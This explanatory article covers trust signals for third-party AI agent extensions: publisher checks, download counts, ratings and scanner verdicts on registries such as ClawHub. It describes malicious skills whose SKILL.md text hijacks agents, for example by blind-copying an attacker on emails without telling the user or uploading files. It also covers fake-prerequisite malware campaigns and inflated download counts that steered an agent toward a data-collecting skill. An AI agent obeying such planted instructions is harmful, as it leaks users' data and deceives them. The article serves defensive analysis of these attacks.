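# Reputation registries and trust scores for third-party AI agent extensions

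## What agent extensions are and why users need a signal of trust

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running commands, editing files and working inside a user's accounts. An agent extension is third-party code or instructions that give an agent a new ability. People mostly find extensions through registries, which list extensions with their publishers and versions. Anyone who meets a registry's rules can publish there. Registries also show publisher names, download counts, ratings, scanner verdicts and badges, which help users who don't know the publisher decide whether to install an extension. Some registries combine these signs into a trust score, a single number or grade. These signs matter because an installed extension often has the user's own access to files, accounts and passwords.

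### Skills, MCP servers, connectors and plugins

The simplest extension is a skill. Under the Agent Skills standard, which Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) developed and then opened to others, a skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions for a task. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents.

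An MCP server is a program or online service that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside systems. According to Anthropic, an MCP server added to Claude appears to the user as a connector, and its permissions match the user's own on the outside service.

A plugin is a bundle of components. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* says these can include connectors, skills, typed shortcuts and helper agents, and OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* adds hooks, which run commands at set points while the agent works. Users who install a plugin get all of its components, including any that its description omits.

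### A calendar skill, from search to first action

Suppose someone who uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, wants help with scheduling. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, lists a skill called *Google Calendar* that is described as able to create events, list calendars and check availability. The listing shows 12 current installs and two scan verdicts, both "Benign". The user can tell from the name which service the skill connects to, but not who wrote it.

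The folder holds only text, so installing it runs no code. To make it work, the user opens an account with Maton, a company that relays requests to Google. The user then copies a secret key into the agent's settings and authorises Maton in the browser to use the calendar.

From then on, the agent loads the skill's name and description every time it starts. When the user asks whether Thursday afternoon is free, the question matches the description, so the agent reads all of SKILL.md into its context, the working text that also holds the user's question. It then runs a few lines of Python from the file. The code sends a request to Maton's server with the user's key, Maton attaches the user's Google authorisation and forwards the request, and the week's events come back. This first use of the user's access looks harmless, but the same key also allows the skill to add, change and delete events,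 and the same file describes how.

According to the scan summary on the listing, Maton, rather than Google, handles the calendar data and login tokens, and users should check whether they trust Maton with them. So "Benign" applies only to the text of the skill, and users have to judge the company behind it themselves. A rival *Google Calendar* listing on ClawHub is labelled "Pass" and directs users to install another plugin, ClawLink. According to that listing's audit notes, the plugin was not among the files the scanner examined.

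### Why the text matters as much as the code

A host agent, which loads an extension and lets it use the agent's permissions, treats the extension's SKILL.md file as instructions. An ordinary software package's documentation can mislead a person, but the computer does not act on it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) warned on the day the format launched that a malicious skill could direct Claude to leak data. It advised users to install skills from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly.

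*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill with this design. Its instructions told the agent to blind-copy an attacker's address on outgoing messages without asking permission or mentioning it. Another skill in the paper's collection told the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions. Neither trick requires code. In the calendar example, one extra sentence telling the agent to invite a certain address to every new event would do similar damage.

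Most people who read such a sentence would stop, but an agent in the middle of a task may not, partly because the attacker also controls how the step is described. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that a malicious skill runs while the agent is trying to finish a job for the user, so reading passwords can look like setting up a login, and gathering files can look like syncing context.

### The buyer's problem

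Someone choosing a skill cannot tell whether it is harmful before installing it. The text may run to hundreds of lines, and only a few may be harmful. Liu and colleagues found a near-perfect copy of a legitimate presentation skill that added three lines to the original's 484. Those lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to someone else's server.

Using the skill may not reveal the harm either. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's emergency response team, describes a ClawHub skill named rankaj that posed as a weather assistant. The skill did fetch the weather, but it also stole the file in which the agent keeps its keys to paid AI services. Economists call products like this credence goods, because buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. Asking earlier users is therefore less reliable than usual, since they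 can honestly report that the forecast was right without knowing about the theft.

Users therefore rely on proxies, visible facts that they hope correlate with the hidden quality. Some proxies are only very loosely related to it. For example, skills.sh's *google-calendar* (2026), a listing in another skill directory, shows 20 installs next to 4.5 thousand GitHub stars. The stars belong to the whole openclaw/skills repository, a collection that includes the skill, so hardly anyone who gave one was judging the calendar skill.

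Honest publishers also need a signal of trust, because dishonest publishers can just as easily claim that their extensions are safe. A badge, count or grade helps users tell the two apart only to the extent that it is harder for a dishonest publisher to obtain than for an honest one.

### Four questions inside one score

Suppose the calendar skill had a score of 80 out of 100. The number could be an answer to any of several questions.

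Identifying an extension's publisher ties the listing to an account, a person or a company, but it does not establish what is in the files. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to push malware into 20 repositories belonging to real developers. A check on the publisher's name would have found no problem with any of the 20.

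Whether a skill is malicious is a question about its developer's intent, and it is easy to confuse with the next question, whether the skill is well made. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a report on 3,016 OpenClaw skills by the Google-owned scanning service VirusTotal, attributes many of the dangerous ones to carelessness, such as passwords left in the code, excessive permissions and unsafe handling of input. A badly made calendar skill can delete the wrong meeting without any attacker involved. Some malware, however, is well made. Two skills for the betting site Polymarket contained what looked like working market search, with a backdoor around line 180 that opened when the user ran a search.

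A skill can change after a user installs it. Publishers can issue new versions, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later. A skill's behaviour can also change while its files stay the same. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, examined a financial-advice skill called money-radar that fetched a product list from the publisher's server before answering any question. The publisher could edit that list to change what every agent using the skill recommended. The calendar skill carries a similar risk because everything passes through Maton, though nothing suggests that Maton abuses this position.

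An average of the four answers is close to useless for this decision, because a strong answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A careless skill from a famous publisher, a careful skill from an unknown publisher, and a well-made skill designed to steal could all score 80.

### ClawHavoc

The first big test of an agent registry came at ClawHub around the end of January 2026, when anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 more, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

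Koi, the security company that uncovered and named the ClawHavoc campaign, audited every skill then on ClawHub (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). It found that 341 of the 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from a single operation. The attackers chose names that people would search for or mistype. Their skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 29 skills named after close misspellings of "clawhub", and 17 that claimed to work with Google services such as Gmail and Calendar.

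The attack was a paragraph in the skill's documentation that told the user, under the heading "Prerequisites", to install a helper program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, a commercial program that steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for logging in to other machines. When VirusTotal examined one of these skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, no antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained almost no code and the harm came from the steps it told users to follow.

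ClawHub's operators first removed skills by hand and added a reporting button, with a rule that hides any skill once three different users have reported it. That rule works only if victims notice the harm, and with credence goods they often can't. Later in February, ClawHub added automatic scanning by VirusTotal, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported. According to OpenClaw's announcement, a language model reads each new skill and judges it "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". The system approves benign skills, puts a warning label on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and rescans skills every day. OpenClaw also called the system "not a silver bullet" and told users that a clean scan does not make a skill safe.

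The cleanup was incomplete at first. On 5 February, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available, with 14,285 downloads in total (this counts downloads, not people who then followed the instructions). Koi kept scanning as the registry grew past 10,700 skills, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious ones in total.

Scanning also failed to stop all harmful skills. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake-prerequisite trick as the original campaign. One of these had an automated verdict of "Pass" and the other had no verdict. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it announced further screening with NVIDIA. By late November, attackers were spreading fake "improved" copies of popular coding skills. ThreatRoundup reported that 487 public repositories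 still carried that malware and that one malicious skill, which had passed three security audits, was still on skills.sh.

Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of AI security risks, identified 49 as likely malicious, under 2%. Antiy CERT found far more, 1,184 malicious packages, because it searched the registry's whole history, including packages the operators had already taken down. Some of the gap comes from timing and some from what each team counted as malicious. Most of the malicious packages that Koi and Antiy counted came from a few sources. Two accounts published 90% of Antiy's 1,184 packages, and *MalSkillBench*, which analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, likewise traced them to a few large campaigns.

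### The 157-skill study

ClawHavoc was an emergency on one registry. The best source for a broader estimate is the study by Liu and colleagues, who set out to confirm malice by watching what skills do. Many surveys instead count skills that match a suspicious pattern, and those counts can reach a quarter of the skills scanned. A match is weak evidence of malice because legitimate skills can match too, such as a password manager that needs to read passwords.

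The team collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community directories, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills on public GitHub pages. They searched these for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to read the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate several times, with a 60-second limit, in a sealed environment that held fake keys as bait, and recorded network traffic, system calls and file access. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the bait to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 separately and confirmed a skill only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157 skills, or 0.16% of those collected.

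That figure is a lower bound, because the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run and 60 seconds is a short test for the rest. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. Scaled up to all the unconfirmed candidates, that would add about 80 skills and bring the rate to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. Nobody knows how many of those hide anything harmful, but if a tenth do, the true rate is several times the published one. *MalSkills* (2026), a later scan, covered 150,108 skills in seven registries and confirmed 400 (0.27%) as malicious by manual review.

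The share of malicious listings was a fraction of a percent across large directories and about 12% on ClawHub in one bad week. Both figures can be right, because a single account could upload hundreds of skills to a registry that held fewer than three thousand, and the share therefore depended heavily on whether a campaign was under way. Neither figure is the chance that a given user installs malware, which depends on what people search for and what the registry shows them first.

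Liu and colleagues found two kinds of attacker. The 110 skills they call Data Thieves download and run outside code, usually to collect passwords and keys. The 16 Agent Hijackers override the agent's instructions so that it works against its user, as the blind-copy email skill did. Only eight skills did both, so a monitor that watches for suspicious downloads will mostly miss the hijackers.

A single actor made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, across 15 industries, and all contained the same 26 lines of text. The shared text included the assurance "Your credentials, your choice", but the skills fetched and ran a script from the attacker's server. Without this actor, the confirmed rate falls by more than half, to about 0.07%.

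The study found 84.2% of the harmful elements (532 of 632) in SKILL.md rather than in program files. The same actor's 85 skills contributed 370 of the 632, so the figure partly reflects one template. But even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, 162 of the remaining 262 (about 62%) would be there too, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of the harmful elements with or without this actor's skills.

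The directories eventually removed or de-listed all 157 skills, which the researchers treat as independent confirmation. This confirmation is fairly weak because a directory has little reason to keep a skill that a security team has reported with evidence. The researchers' remark that users "had no way to distinguish malicious skills from benign alternatives" in the months before the reports is more telling.

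### What registries offer instead

Registries and marketplaces try to supply that missing way with a handful of mechanisms:

- publisher checks, which tie a listing to an account, a web domain or a verified organisation
- download counts and user ratings, which pool the experience of earlier users
- scanner verdicts and automated trust grades
- review before listing, in which the operator examines an extension before anyone can install it
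- certification tiers and curated catalogues, where an operator vouches for a chosen few
- removal and version control, which withdraw bad releases and hold an installation to one exact version

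## Publisher identity: accounts, namespaces and verification

Publisher checks help users see whose extension they are installing and make it harder for a banned publisher to return quickly under a new identity. The available checks differ mainly in how much that new identity would cost, which ranges from almost nothing to a substantial amount.

### From an email address to a deposit

An email address is the weakest check. A confirmation link proves only that the publisher can read mail sent to the address. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) points out that anyone can get another address from a free service, so an owner whose address is banned can replace it in a few minutes.

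An aged code-hosting account takes slightly longer to replace. ClawHub's one-week minimum age for GitHub accounts seems to have risen since ClawHavoc. A user's publishing guide on ClawHub quotes an error message requiring 14 days. The rule proves only that someone opened the account before the cut-off, so it slows down an attacker who starts today but not one who opened fifty accounts last month.

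Checking that a publisher controls a web domain can provide strong evidence of its identity if users already know the domain, since a stranger can't easily take over a bank's website. If the domain is new and unfamiliar, the check proves little more than that someone paid roughly ten dollars for a year's registration. GitHub's *About marketplace badges* describes a badge that combines this check with a confirmed email address and a requirement that the organisation's members use two-factor login. GitHub warns on the same page that it does not inspect the publisher's code.

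Proof of legal identity, such as a passport or a company registration, gives the police someone to look for and lets the operator recognise a banned person who applies again. Criminals can still use stolen documents or shell companies.

A publisher can put down a deposit without giving a name, and loses the money if the operator finds misconduct. The deposit shows that the publisher was willing to risk that sum, but someone still has to decide what counts as misconduct. None of these checks helps much when an attacker has stolen an honest publisher's login.

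### How the MCP Registry ties a name to an owner

The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, uses accounts and domains to control who can publish under which name. This is called namespace authentication, a namespace being the first part of a server's name, which identifies its owner. Suppose a GitHub user called alice has written a weather server. Model Context Protocol's documentation and Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* describe the process:

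1. Alice writes a file called server.json, which contains the server's name, io.github.alice/weather-server, and the location of its package, for example on npm, a registry for JavaScript code.
2. She puts the same name inside the package, in a field called mcpName.
3. She logs in through a publishing tool, which gives her a code to enter on GitHub. Once GitHub confirms her account, the registry issues a temporary token for names beginning with io.github.alice/.
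4. She publishes. The registry refuses the listing if the name falls outside her namespace or the package lacks the matching field.

The field inside the package stops Alice from listing someone else's package as her own, because she can't edit it.

Companies can use a domain instead. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Registry CLI Tool*, the owner of acme.com can publish under names that begin with com.acme/. The owner creates a cryptographic key pair and puts the public key in the domain's DNS settings (public records that only the domain's controller can edit) or in a file at a fixed address on its website. At login, the publishing tool signs the current time with the private key. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature.

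The registry now lets only the Owners of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name. Previously, any member could publish or overwrite servers under that name, including junior members and anyone who had joined a large open-source group.

These rules stop a stranger from publishing com.acme/payments, but the stranger can still buy acme-payments.com and publish com.acme-payments/server with a valid signature. The rules protect users only if users know which domain the real company uses and the marketplace shows the full name.

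The rules also don't cover how a server behaves. The registry stores descriptions and links, and the code is hosted elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's overview of the registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse the listings, although maintainers can take down malicious servers manually. Someone who owns a domain can therefore pass every check and publish a server that steals passwords.

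### The skill called "clawhub"

Impersonation is easiest where anyone can claim a trusted name. In early February 2026, a ClawHub user called zaycv published a skill named "clawhub", presenting it as the registry's official command-line tool for managing skills. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, a report by the security company Snyk, records 7,743 downloads by the time a researcher noticed it on 2 February. The skill's description promised faster publishing through "advanced caching and compression", which would appeal to developers who already used the registry often. As in ClawHavoc, the instructions told users to install a fake prerequisite. The Windows download was hosted by a GitHub account that the attacker had created for the campaign.

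Under the MCP Registry's rules, the skill's name would have been something like io.github.zaycv/clawhub. The attacker could still have published it, but a careful user would have had reason to ask why an official tool was in zaycv's namespace.

ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February. Later that day, Snyk found a renamed copy, "clawdhub1", which already had nearly 100 installations. Returning under a new name to escape a bad record is called whitewashing. The attacker may not have needed a new account, since Snyk's advice to users links both skills to zaycv.

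ClawHub has since added stronger penalties. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users can report impersonation, and brand owners have a process for claiming their names. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can automatically warn those who cross a threshold. If the signs persist after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account, though a ban is a serious penalty only if a new account is hard to get.

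### Why free names make newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick studied this problem with a simple game. In each round, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up an identity's full history, but players can freely swap their identity for a new one, and nobody can then tell them from real newcomers.

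If identities were permanent, the players could keep cheating rare by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. This doesn't work when identities are free, because a player can cheat for the extra payoff of 1, then change names and be treated as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single accident or vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

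A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this because an established identity is worth having later. The dues must be just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and then starting again under a new identity. If a fraction α of the players leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). For example, if a tenth leave, newcomers must be cheated in about 53% of their first rounds, and the average payoff is about 0.95.

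An old identity has to be worth more than a new one, or cheats will keep switching identities. One way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established participants. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Newcomers therefore lose value, although nearly all of them have done nothing wrong, and they recover only part of the loss once they are established.

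On a skill registry, new publishers might face warning labels, a low place in search results or months with hardly any users. The registry can't tell a student who publishes an excellent calendar skill from a banned thief with a new account, so both would be treated the same way. The repeated game matches a registry only roughly, because its players care about many future rounds, while a malware author may need only one successful week.

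### What an entry fee would have to cost

A registry could charge for new accounts instead of distrusting them. Suppose a thief can steal an average of $200 through a new account before the registry bans it. With a $5 entry fee, the thief makes $195 per account, or $3,900 from twenty accounts, so the fee would do little to deter theft. The profit disappears only when the fee reaches $200, but most hobbyists would not pay that much to give away a calendar skill. A $50 fee would still leave the thief $150 per account while turning away many hobbyists.

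Differences in wealth make this worse. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given fee hurts a wealthy player only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee must therefore exceed 100 to deter the wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from a lifetime of honest play, and so stays out.

Reducing how much a thief can steal can work better than raising the fee. If the registry caught thieves quickly enough to cut the average theft from $200 to $4, a $5 fee would be enough.

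A refundable $200 deposit is also easier on honest publishers than a $200 fee. At 5% interest it costs them $10 a year, provided they have $200 to spare. They could also lose the deposit through a mistaken ban, and a 2% chance of that adds an expected $4. Friedman and Resnick noted that deposits, unlike plain fees, need a central authority to judge misconduct, and that people online often distrust such authorities.

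Their own proposal was a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the person is, then signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic blind signature. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other members can tell that the holder has no second pseudonym of this kind, without learning the holder's real name. Banned members could return only under an ordinary pseudonym, which everyone would distrust. The scheme would spare honest newcomers both the fee and the suspicion, but it depends on an intermediary that can reliably tell one person from another.

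### Android developer verification

Google is requiring Android developers to verify their real identities, even if they never use its app store. According to Wombatech's *Google will require developer verification for Android apps outside the Play Store* (2025), developers must provide details including a legal name, postal address and email address. They must also register each app. A system service on the phone then checks whether an app belongs to a verified developer.

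The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google will extend it to every country from January 2027, starting with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and reaching all other sources over several months. Google says that registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installs. The rule covers certified devices, which ship with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

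Google lets students and hobbyists avoid the full check by opening a limited account, which requires no fee or government ID. They can share their apps with up to 50 authorised devices, a cap that Google raised from 20. The cap limits the damage a new account can do, much like reducing the thief's takings in the fee example.

Experienced users can also install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, which includes a 24-hour wait (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*). Google's *Android developer verification* presents the flow's checkpoints as protection against scammers who pressure people into installing malware. Developers can also bypass the check with adb, a tool for installing apps from a computer.

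Google's main argument for verification is that it would hinder whitewashing. In the company's original announcement, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) argued that verification would make it much harder for an attacker to release another harmful app soon after Google removed the first. Frey compared verification to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google reported over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than on Google Play. By March 2026, Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, put the figure for sources outside the official store at over 90 times.

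Those figures show that sideloaded apps are riskier, but not how much identity checks would help. Google Play has required verification since 2023, but it also screens the apps, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Frey wrote that verification had helped on Google Play but gave no numbers. The new rule had been in force for only two months by the end of November, so its effect on malware is still hard to judge.

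Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that developers must pay a fee, provide government ID, accept Google's terms, provide evidence of the private key they use to sign apps, and list all their current and future app identifiers. More broadly, it argues that people who bought an open device should decide what runs on it, and that developers should not need Google's approval to share an app with friends. According to the campaign, F-Droid has called the rule an "existential threat". Mehta (2026) reports in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that the store is nevertheless preparing a complete rewrite of its app.

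The campaign warns on its home page that Google will block unregistered apps "with no opt-out". That is too strong, because users can still install them through the advanced flow or adb, although the advanced flow's one-day wait will probably put off many ordinary users. The limited accounts also address part of the objection to fees and ID, but only for small projects, since even a free app with 51 users exceeds the cap.

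The privacy objection is harder to meet. Friedman and Resnick noted that whistle-blowers and political dissidents have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone who writes an app for evading censorship may not want any company to hold their legal name, however well it guards the records. A pseudonym issued only once to each person would reduce that risk, but Google's full accounts require a legal name.

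### The Visual Studio Code check mark

The extension marketplace for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, faces many of the same problems as a skill registry. Extensions have the same permissions as the editor, so they can read and write files, run other programs and connect to the internet.

Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* defines a "verified publisher", marked with a blue check, as one that has proved ownership of a domain and been in good standing on the marketplace for at least six months. The badge used to be easier to get. Cyber Security News' *VS Code Marketplace Flaw Let Attackers Include Malicious Extensions* reports researchers' finding that anyone could join the verified publishers, about the top 4%, by buying a domain. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) announced a stricter requirement of six months of good standing for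 both the domain and the publisher's extensions.

The six-month requirement works like Friedman and Resnick's dues. A publisher who loses the badge must now spend half a year earning another, instead of just buying a new domain. A patient attacker could still publish a harmless colour theme, wait six months and then release something malicious, or prepare several accounts this way at once. Good standing also depends on someone noticing bad behaviour. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110, but those figures exclude any malware that nobody had flagged.

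To prevent impersonation, the marketplace separately blocks names that users could easily mistake for a popular publisher's. A similar rule at ClawHub might have stopped a stranger from calling a skill "clawhub".

Since version 1.97, the editor has also asked users to confirm that they trust a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. If that extension depends on others, the same confirmation covers their publishers. A user who checks that the extension's own publisher has a blue mark can therefore end up trusting several other publishers without one.

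## Download counts and community ratings

A publisher check identifies who released an extension. Download counts and ratings reflect the choices and opinions of people who have already installed it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that ClawHub shows a skill's download count and stars next to its scan results. A star is a single mark of approval, like a GitHub star, whereas browser and mobile stores ask users for a rating from 1 to 5.

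Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected all 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June 2026 and found that 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Only 1.72% had a comment. The skills had 62 million downloads in total, but the top tenth accounted for 47% of them, and half of all skills had 515 or fewer. So for most listings the download count is the only sign of other users, and a few thousand downloads are enough to make a skill look popular.

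### How ratings become a ranking

Suppose a store lists two calendar extensions. Newcomer has five ratings, all 5 stars. Veteran has 200 ratings that average 4.5. The simplest way to rank them is by the plain mean:

mean = sum of ratings / number of ratings

Newcomer wins by 5.0 to 4.5, even though all five ratings could have come from the publisher's friends.

A Bayesian average reduces this problem by starting every extension off with some imaginary ratings of ordinary quality:

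score = (C × m + sum of ratings) / (C + n)

Here n is the number of real ratings, m is the rating expected for an unknown extension, and C is the number of imaginary ratings. With m = 3.5 and C = 20, Newcomer scores (70 + 25) / 25 = 3.8 and Veteran scores (70 + 900) / 220 = 4.41, so Veteran ranks first.

The store has to choose C, and both low and high values have drawbacks. If C is only 1, Newcomer ranks first again, 4.75 to 4.50. If C is very large, an excellent new extension stays near the average until hundreds of people have rated it, which is a mild version of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described.

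Some systems collect only good and bad reports, with no stars. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for this case. With r good reports and s bad ones, the expected chance of a good outcome next time is:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An extension with no reports starts at 0.5. Five good reports raise it to 6/7, or 0.86, while 180 good and 20 bad reports give 181/202, or 0.90. This is the same calculation as a Bayesian average with an expected value of 0.5 and two imaginary reports. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the reports. The curve's standard deviation is 0.12 after the five reports and 0.02 after the 200, so a store could also show users how certain each score is.

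All of these formulas estimate how satisfied the next user will be. If a skill works well and steals passwords without being caught, a thousand positive ratings will give it a beta score of 0.999, which is an accurate estimate of satisfaction but doesn't measure security.

Averaging also hides rare warnings. Suppose a third calendar extension steals passwords, and 195 of its 200 raters notice nothing and give it 5 stars. The other five discover the theft and give it 1 star. The extension's Bayesian average is still 4.77, well above Veteran's 4.41.

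### Two experiments on ClawHub

In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a test skill called "What Would Elon Do" on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub. The skill promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, anyone who used it saw a harmless message saying they had been hacked. O'Reilly also wrote a script that added about 4,000 downloads to the skill's count.

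That took the skill to the top of the download chart, and real users followed. Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users* reports 16 developers in seven countries within eight hours. O'Reilly told The Stack that the counter didn't limit the rate of requests or check whether one person was downloading the same skill repeatedly. The page therefore showed the number of requests, which users took to be the number of people. O'Reilly said that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, started work on fixes immediately.

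The registry had better defences by March, when the security company Silverfort tried something similar. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that the normal download route now limited the rate of requests and ignored repeat downloads of a skill by the same user or internet address within an hour. But the developers had accidentally left a second route to the counter open to the public. That route had neither protection, and it didn't check whether the caller had permission to change the count.

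Silverfort advertised its test skill as a way to manage Outlook email and calendars. The skill also sent Silverfort the user's login name and the computer's network name, roughly the information a cautious attacker would collect first. The researchers faked more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's team fixed it in under 24 hours.

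The researchers then asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose their skill, explaining that it had the highest score. ClawHub's search based that score partly on how well a skill's text matched the request and partly on its downloads, so the false count contributed to a number that seemed neutral. A person browsing the site could have wondered why a new skill had 20,000 downloads, but the agent made its choice from each skill's name, summary and score.

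Neither experiment measured how much the false count helped. That would have required a similar skill with an accurate count for comparison, since an Outlook tool might have found some users anyway. The 3,900 figure also counts runs, so someone who used the skill every morning would be counted six times. The agent test was a single demonstration by a company promoting its own skill-scanning plugin. Still, sixteen people installed O'Reilly's joke skill within hours, and Silverfort's logs came from real machines, so strangers did give both skills access to their agents.

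Fixing the counter solves only part of the problem, because attackers can also generate real downloads, which a working counter will include. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who uploaded 428 harmless versions of an npm package in two hours. The releases triggered automated traffic, and the package had more than 30,000 downloads when the attackers added a malicious version three days later. Few of those downloads can have reflected a developer's decision to use the package.

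Malware on ClawHub has also accumulated high download counts. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports that omnicogg, a malicious skill posing as a tool for connecting to many services, had over 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks. That figure may have been inflated, but it is nearly ten times the median that Xiong and Zhang found in June.

### Whether ratings warn users about harmful extensions

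Even if nobody manipulated them, ratings would be a useful safety signal only if harmful extensions were rated lower than safe ones. Google (2024) seems to assume they are, since its safety advice for Chrome lists ratings and reviews among the information that should help people decide whether an extension is safe.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) compares extensions that had known problems with extensions that had none. The first group includes extensions that Google removed between July 2020 and May 2023 for containing malware or breaking store policies. It also includes 184 extensions that earlier research had found to be vulnerable, meaning that they had security flaws an attacker could exploit.

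| Group | Extensions | Share with no ratings | Median rating, where rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10,426 | 52.12% | 4.997 |
| Policy violation | 15,404 | 58.63% | 5 |
| Vulnerable | 184 | 47.32% | 4.571 |
| No known problem | 226,762 | 31.52% | 5 |

Malware had an almost perfect median rating, and scores did not differ significantly between the four groups. Users had ample time to notice problems, since malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. One, called TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years.

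Medians this close to 5 are a fairly weak way to tell the groups apart. About 64% of the store's extensions had fewer than 100 users, so many of these ratings probably come from only a few votes, which often average exactly 5. A Bayesian average might have separated the groups a little better, but it could not have helped much with the half of malicious extensions that had no ratings.

On these figures, about 6.3% of unrated extensions were malware, compared with 3.0% of rated ones. A missing rating is therefore a reason for some extra care, but a poor reason to reject an extension, since most unrated extensions had no known problem.

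Hsu and colleagues suggest that users gave harmful extensions high ratings because they didn't know about the harm. They also consider fake reviews but doubt that these were widespread, because half of the harmful extensions had no reviews. That argument is weak, because the lack of reviews on one half doesn't show whether the reviews on the other half are real. An attacker who bought reviews for some extensions and not others would produce the same pattern.

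Older evidence supports the view that users mostly don't notice when an extension is harmful. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2016) identified 218 Chrome extensions that spied on their users. These extensions had a median rating of 4.4, and the spread of their ratings resembled that of all other extensions. Users had commented on 103 of the 218. A search of those comments for words such as "steal", "tracking" and "malware" found hints of suspicion for only 12 extensions.

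It would be surprising if users had judged credence goods like these much better, because they rate what they can see, such as speed and usefulness. If a calendar tool steals someone's password in March, they may not lose an account until June, and by then they have little reason to suspect a tool that still works perfectly. The thief also has reason to keep the tool working, because users uninstall broken tools.

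Agent skills probably make this even harder, because users may see only the agent's final answer, whereas users of a browser extension at least see the pages it changes. Even the email skill that blind-copied messages could have earned honest 5-star ratings, because it did send users' email.

### What false popularity costs

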